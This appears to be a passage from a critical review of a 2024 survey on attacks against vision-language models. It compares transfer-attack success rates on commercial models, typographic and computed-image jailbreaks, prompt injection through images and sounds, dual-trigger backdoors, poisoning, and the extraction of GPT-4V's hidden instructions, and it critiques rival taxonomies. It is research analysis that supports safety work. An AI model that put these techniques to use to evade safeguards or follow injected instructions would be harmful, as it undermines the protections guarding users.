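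Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial models with 100 target images. It succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The criterion was loose, because they showed the model an altered image with a text, asked how relevant the text was, and counted "partially relevant" as success. But Zhao and colleagues' attack scored between 0% and 2% on the same test, so the loose criterion alone can't explain the result. For Claude and Microsoft Copilot, Zhang and colleagues show only examples. Their abstract overstates these results when it says that the attack "seamlessly transfers" to all four companies' systems, since the attack failed on most images in both measured cases.

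Much of the gain came from using several surrogate encoders. In a test where models matched images with descriptions, *AnyAttack* scored 17.5% with one encoder and 44.8% with two more. The best rival method scored 24.8%, so the large-scale training beat it only with the additional encoders. Dong and colleagues had also found that adding encoders helped against Bard.

By 2026 transfer attacks were working far better on some leading models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that its improvements raised success rates from 98% to 100% on GPT-5, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026) also reports successful attacks on GPT-5 and on Grok-4. These results remove the doubt about whether altered images transfer at all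 to some of the strongest models of 2025. Success still depends on the product, as the low rate for Claude shows, though the cause of the difference is unclear.

Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024, after experiments with more than 40 open models, that images computed to jailbreak one model had little or no effect on others. Neither preparing an image on several models at once nor choosing a target with the same vision encoder solved the problem. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, likewise write that earlier computed jailbreaks "transfer poorly", because the patterns are fitted too closely to the one model used to prepare them. They propose a method to overcome this, so poor transfer may be due more to the available techniques than to a permanent barrier.

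The difference probably comes from which part of the model each attack has to control. To make a model describe a dog as a boat, an attacker only has to make the vision encoder represent the dog like a boat. The language model then works normally and describes a boat. Vision encoders resemble one another, so the same change has a fair chance of working on other models.

A computed jailbreak must also push the language model past its safety training and keep it there for a whole answer. The attacker tunes the image through one adapter and language model, and another model may respond differently to the same signals. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared encoder did not help jailbreaks transfer, and Dong and colleagues' finding that encoders made better surrogates against Bard than whole models did.

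One exception is Gong and colleagues' pictures of text, which jailbroke several models without any tuning because all those models could read. So a jailbreak can carry over when it relies on an ability that models share. To test the explanation directly, researchers could compare attacks that seek a false description with attacks that seek a forbidden answer, using the same surrogates, targets and noise limits for both.

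### Attacks on image and text together

In the third direction, Liu and colleagues say that attackers usually design changes to the image and the text separately, and suggest that coordinated changes could be more effective and harder to detect. One of their examples is a backdoor that requires one trigger in the image and another in the question, so someone testing either input alone would not activate it.

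The survey had already described an attack that coordinated image and text. In May 2024, Ruofan Wang and colleagues computed a jailbreak image and then adjusted it together with a string of text added to the request. They had full access to the model, so the open question was whether an attacker could do the same without that access.

Later work has moved towards that. One design uses only queries to compute a faint texture for images and a change to the prompt at the same time, and includes a term that pulls the two changes in the same direction. However, it limits the text change in the space of numbers that represent words, and users of an ordinary chatbot can submit only the words themselves. The attack would have to be converted back into text, which could weaken it.

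Coordination need not be mathematical, either. A person wrote the typed prompt on which Gong and colleagues' pictures depended.

### Data bias and human attackers

The open problem on data bias combines two ideas. One is to find a bias the model has already learned and choose inputs that bring it out. The other is to plant a small bias during training that appears only under certain conditions, which is hard to distinguish from the poisoning and backdoor attacks already in the survey's taxonomy.

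The survey's references give little support for calling either subliminal manipulation or bias amplification an attack. For "subliminal manipulation attack", the survey cites *Men Also Like Shopping*, a 2017 paper by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which showed that models can exaggerate associations between gender and activities in their training data and proposed a way to limit this. The paper is relevant to how bias grows, but it involves no subliminal attack. For "bias amplification attacks", the survey cites only a paper on removing gender bias from word representations and a general survey of fairness in machine learning.

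The query and transfer attacks described above don't address this problem, because they alter images rather than training data. Xu and colleagues' poisoning experiment, which predates the survey, comes closer because it strengthened LLaVA-1.5's existing tendency to describe video games as healthy. To test the survey's first idea, researchers would have to leave the training data unchanged, measure such a tendency with neutral questions, and see how much an attacker could increase it by choosing ordinary pictures and wording.

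On human and AI collaboration, Liu and colleagues propose that people supply the initial idea and AI tools refine it, or that attackers add social engineering, which means manipulating the people who use a system. Not all the references fit here either. For social engineering, the survey cites Kevin Mitnick's book on the subject, but also the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, which is about gradients.

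The survey had already described relevant work on this problem too. Yuanwei Wu and colleagues, including the survey's co-author Pan Zhou, extracted GPT-4V's hidden instructions, turned them into jailbreak prompts and improved the prompts by hand. Maan Qraitem and colleagues asked models to suggest the misleading text most likely to fool them. In both cases a person used a model's own output to attack it. Neither study, as the survey describes it, compares the combined effort with a person or a program working alone, so it is unclear how much the collaboration adds.

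By using printed patches, Liu, Chen and Hu addressed one part of the complaint, that attacks had stayed purely digital. Their patches do not involve deceiving a person.

### Common benchmarks

The last direction covers standard attack benchmarks, tests that are updated as new attacks appear, detailed taxonomies, and agreed measures of robustness. Benchmarks already existed in 2024. The survey describes AVIBench, which Hao Zhang and colleagues used to test 14 open models and two closed ones, and JailBreakV-28K, which tests whether jailbreaks written for language models also work on LVLMs. But the field lacked a benchmark that researchers felt obliged to use when they introduced new attacks.

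The three query-only attacks come from overlapping groups of authors, each including Daizong Liu. All three papers report results for LLaVA-1.5 on MS-COCO images and repeat the attack of Zhao and colleagues for comparison. The table gives average similarity to the target text.

| Paper | Main target text | Text encoder used for scoring | Zhao and colleagues' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
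| *Pandora’s Box* | "Unknown" | Sentence-BERT | 0.626 | 0.830 |
| Liu, Chen and Hu | "I don't know" | Sentence-BERT | 0.596 | 0.890 |
| Ai and colleagues | "Unknown" | CLIP | 0.681 | 0.865 |

The papers nominally use the same model and image collection, but their scores for the same older attack vary by 0.085, while the new attacks differ by only 0.060, so readers can't use these figures to rank the new attacks. The papers also differ in how much they let the attacker change the image and in which version of the older attack they repeat.

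Promptfoo's vulnerability database catalogues new attacks, which is a start on the second part of the proposal. A developer would still have to rerun those attacks on each new model to find out whether an old weakness had returned.

A benchmark that dealt with the problems in these experiments would specify the exact version of each model, the images, the target texts and the number of attempts. It would require scores for unaltered images, which HardPatch's commercial tests lack, and success rates alongside average similarity. It would also count every query, including those the attacker uses for preparation.

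## How others have used the survey and classified attacks differently

### The claim to be first

Daizong Liu and colleagues describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first comprehensive survey of attacks on LVLMs, and they explain what three earlier surveys lack. *Breaking Down the Defenses*, by Chowdhury and colleagues, covers text-only language models. *Unbridled Icarus*, by Fan and colleagues, covers the risks of image inputs and so leaves out attacks through the typed prompt. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text*, which Xin Liu and colleagues posted in February 2024, is the most similar of the three. It covers the same kind of model, and Daizong Liu and colleagues object only that its taxonomy is "relatively incomplete and coarse".

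Two groups that published rival surveys in February 2025 found Xin Liu's survey lacking in depth. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, write that it lacks a detailed taxonomy. Mang Ye and colleagues, in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, call it a concise overview without in-depth analysis. Both groups had a reason to find fault with earlier surveys, but their agreement is still some evidence that the criticism is fair. Daizong Liu and colleagues' claim to have written the first comprehensive survey therefore holds if "comprehensive" means covering attacks through images and text, both during training and during use. If it only means surveying the safety of these models, Xin Liu was first, as Daizong Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

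Their list omits *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a review of jailbreaks that Siyuan Wang and colleagues posted in June 2024, a few weeks before the survey. This is odd because Liu and colleagues cite the review elsewhere and call it a comprehensive overview of jailbreak methods, benchmarks and defences. Including it would not have refuted their claim, since it covers only one kind of attack. But jailbreaks account for 16 of the 41 papers in their taxonomy, and readers of the list would not learn from it that a review of that whole area already existed.

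### Where the four categories overlap

The taxonomy has 47 listings for those 41 papers, because six papers appear in two categories. Five of the six are under both jailbreaks and prompt injection:

- Gong and colleagues' pictures of text
- Qi and colleagues' computed images
- MM-SafetyBench, the set of test images and questions by Xin Liu and colleagues
- the jailbreak prompts that Yuanwei Wu and colleagues made from GPT-4V's hidden instructions
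- an attack by Shayegani and colleagues, who paired a vague typed request with an image that the vision encoder represents as something dangerous

The prompt injection category contains only eight papers, of which just three belong to it alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted instructions in images and sounds. Qraitem and colleagues put misleading words on a picture so that the model misidentifies what it shows. Chen and colleagues got a model to reveal personal information it had been told to protect. Only the first of these clearly involves instructions that a model follows against its user's wishes. The survey therefore uses "prompt injection" mostly to mean jailbreaks placed in a prompt.

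Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection in a short note, writing that the four types "are not entirely independent". They define adversarial attacks, prompt injection and data poisoning by how and at what stage the attacker manipulates the data, but define jailbreaks by their aim. Their example is a paper by Tao and colleagues, who planted a backdoor to jailbreak a model, so it belongs under both data poisoning and jailbreaks.

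This is a good defence of overlap in general, since an attack can be classified by both its method and its aim without contradiction. But every attack then needs both classifications. If a jailbreak is defined by its aim, each jailbreak should also have a second entry for its method, and ten of the sixteen have none.

The clearest case is the six jailbreak papers whose attacks were computed. They use what the survey calls adversarial perturbations, the technique by which it defines adversarial attacks. By the reasoning in the note, all six should also appear under adversarial attacks, but none does. Two of them, by Qi and by Shayegani, are instead listed a second time under prompt injection. This conflicts with how the survey separates prompt injection from adversarial attacks, which is that attackers generally do not produce injected content by end-to-end training. Yet the survey says that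 the researchers behind Shayegani's attack "optimize end-to-end". Bagdasaryan and colleagues also computed their changes, so at least three of the eight papers under prompt injection have the feature that is supposed to mark adversarial attacks.

The reply explains why a paper may appear twice, but not why these papers appear where they do. The survey offers the start of a better answer in its suggestions for future work, which include taxonomies that classify an attack by the kind of input it targets, its method and its impact. A scheme with a separate label for each could record both Qi's aim and Qi's method.

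### Three alternatives

Dai and colleagues come close to such a scheme. They call the survey's taxonomy "inherently contradictory" without giving an example. They classify every attack twice, once by aim and once by method. The three aims are jailbreaking, which gets the model to produce something it should have refused; camouflage, which gets it to answer wrongly; and exploitation, which makes it waste time and energy. The four methods are changes to the image, text prompts computed with gradients, deceptive prompts that an ordinary person could write, and typography, which puts harmful instructions into an image as text.

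Their distinction between jailbreaks and camouflage attacks is useful because a successful jailbreak produces a sensible answer to a forbidden request, while a camouflage attack produces an answer that does not fit the question. They also treat exploitation as a separate category, whereas Liu and colleagues had put Gao's attack, which makes a model give needlessly long answers, among the adversarial attacks, alongside attempts to make a model misdescribe a picture.

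The scheme doesn't show when an attack takes place. Dai and colleagues explain backdoors in their background section but give them no category. They discuss a driving model that Ni and colleagues had trained to accelerate when it sees a pedestrian holding a red balloon. Under the scheme, the aim of this attack is camouflage and its method is a change to the image, so it is grouped with attacks that never alter the training data. Neither label would help a developer decide whether to check the training data or the images that users upload. Prompt injection has no category of its own either. If an altered image makes a model misuse its tools, Dai and colleagues count that as camouflage, even though the attacker mainly wants the model to take an action.

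Ye and colleagues first divide attacks by stage, separating those on a finished model from those on its training. They divide defences the same way, so a reader can look for a defence at the stage where the attack happens. They note that attacks on finished models often combine several strategies, so they sort these by the attacker's access to the model. Their table has 14 white-box entries, seven gray-box and seven black-box. It has separate columns for aim, strategy and type of input, where an attack can have more than one mark. This handles overlap more neatly than listing the same paper in two places.

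Sorting attacks by access is awkward, however, because researchers disagree about the labels. Ye and colleagues class Dong's attack on Bard as gray-box, as Liu and colleagues did, but in the same passage they call Bard a black-box model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) class the same attack as black-box in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. They also put Zhao's study in both the gray-box and black-box rows of one table.

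Ye and colleagues rightly criticise the 2024 survey for including too little on defences and evaluation. Their own survey covers both at length and includes safety tests of Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are too harsh in saying that the 2024 survey lacks a focused discussion of attacks specific to models with several kinds of input. Liu and colleagues record whether each adversarial attack and jailbreak alters the image, the text or both, and they name coordinated attacks as an open problem.

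Jain and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, published their survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It also covers sound and video. They argue that sorting by type of input splits up related attacks, because the same construction can work through a picture or a recording. They sort by the attacker's main objective instead, and arrive at four families:

- integrity attacks, which make answers wrong or misleading
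- safety and jailbreak attacks
- control and injection attacks, which make the model follow the attacker's instructions
- poisoning and backdoor attacks

These families are close to the survey's four categories under different names, and they share one of its problems, because poisoning is a method of attack and not an objective. Xu and colleagues poisoned data to make a model misidentify people, whereas Tao and colleagues did it to cause a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues therefore count Tao's paper in two families. Still, it is the only one of the 65 works they count by family that appears twice, compared with six of the survey's 41.

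The more original part of Jain and colleagues' work links each attack to the weaknesses it exploits. For example, they trace the universal patch in *Pandora's Box* to the way models process images, the embedding space (the numerical space in which models compare images with words), and the use of the same representations for many tasks. If two attacks with different aims exploit the same weakness, one repair might stop both, and a classification by aim alone would not show that. But they based these links on their reading of the papers and ran no experiments to test them. Some of the finer sorting is also inconsistent, since their text discusses Qi's attack among jailbreaks that combine several kinds of input, but their table lists it among those that use only one.

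### FigStep under the four schemes

*FigStep*, Gong and colleagues' attack with pictures of text, is a good test because it is simple and all four groups classify it.

| Scheme | Main category | Further labels |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak and prompt injection | Prompt manipulation; injection through one type of input |
| Dai and colleagues | Jailbreak | Typography |
| Ye and colleagues | Attack on a finished model | Black-box; malicious typography |
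| Jain and colleagues | Safety and jailbreak | Black-box; poor integration of image and text; weakness in the embedding space |

Everyone agrees that the attack aims to jailbreak the model, which Ye and colleagues record in a column of their table. The classifications differ in what else a developer can learn from them. "Typography" is the most practical label because it suggests looking for text in images, as OpenAI's tool for GPT-4V did. "Prompt manipulation" could mean almost anything. The survey's label, which describes injection through a single type of input, is also slightly misleading because the attack depends on the typed prompt as well.

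Jain and colleagues' explanation of why *FigStep* works is only partly convincing. They attribute it to weakness in the embedding space and poor integration of image and text. They describe the first as a problem with inputs that look harmless to a person but mislead the model once it has converted them into numbers. But a picture of a forbidden request doesn't look harmless, and the model reads it correctly. The second is closer to Gong and colleagues' own explanation, a gap in safety training. Elsewhere in their survey, Jain and colleagues also cite *FigStep* as an example of weaknesses in processing images and in processing text. A developer given four causes for one simple attack would not know which to fix first.

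The two labels from Dai and colleagues and the stage from Ye and colleagues would be enough to choose a defence in this case. Under these labels, *FigStep* is a jailbreak that uses typography to attack a finished model. The labels would also distinguish it from Qi's computed image and Tao's backdoor, which have the same aim but call for different defences.

### Citations and the online paper list

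All three rival surveys cite the 2024 survey, but none adopts its taxonomy. Dai and colleagues and Ye and colleagues discuss it mainly to explain what their own work adds. Jain and colleagues mention it once, as an example of a survey limited to one pair of input types.

The four families of Jain and colleagues resemble the survey's four categories, but this is weak evidence of influence because the terms were already common. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 paper for prompt injection. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also lists prompt injection and jailbreaking among the new forms of attack that came with LVLMs.

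Dai and colleagues have more in common with the survey's background material. They describe target models by the same three parts and distinguish the same three ways of judging success. They may have taken these from the survey, or both groups may have followed common practice in the field.

Researchers who classify attacks differently also agree with the survey's criticism of measurement. Dai and colleagues point out that one study may count a jailbreak only if the answer contains particular derogatory words, while another counts harmful answers without those words. A year later Jain and colleagues still described the ways of testing these models as fragmented.

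The taxonomy is used most visibly in Awesome-LVLM-Attack, the authors' own online paper list, which the survey's abstract links to. By August 2025, the list had added a fifth group for attacks on particular applications, with papers on robotics and medicine, according to SourcePulse's *Awesome-LVLM-Attack*, a page on a site that describes software projects. A similar page, Context Awesome's *awesome-lvlm-attack*, showed a sixth group for benchmarks in June 2026. It also showed 228 entries, more than five times the number of papers in the survey's taxonomy, although the benchmarks account for some of the growth.

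The applications group follows yet another sorting principle, since an attack on a medical model can also be a jailbreak or a backdoor. Context Awesome also counted 555 stars for the list. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, so the count reflects interest in the list but doesn't show whether people use its categories. Dai and colleagues and Ye and colleagues each maintain a competing paper list.
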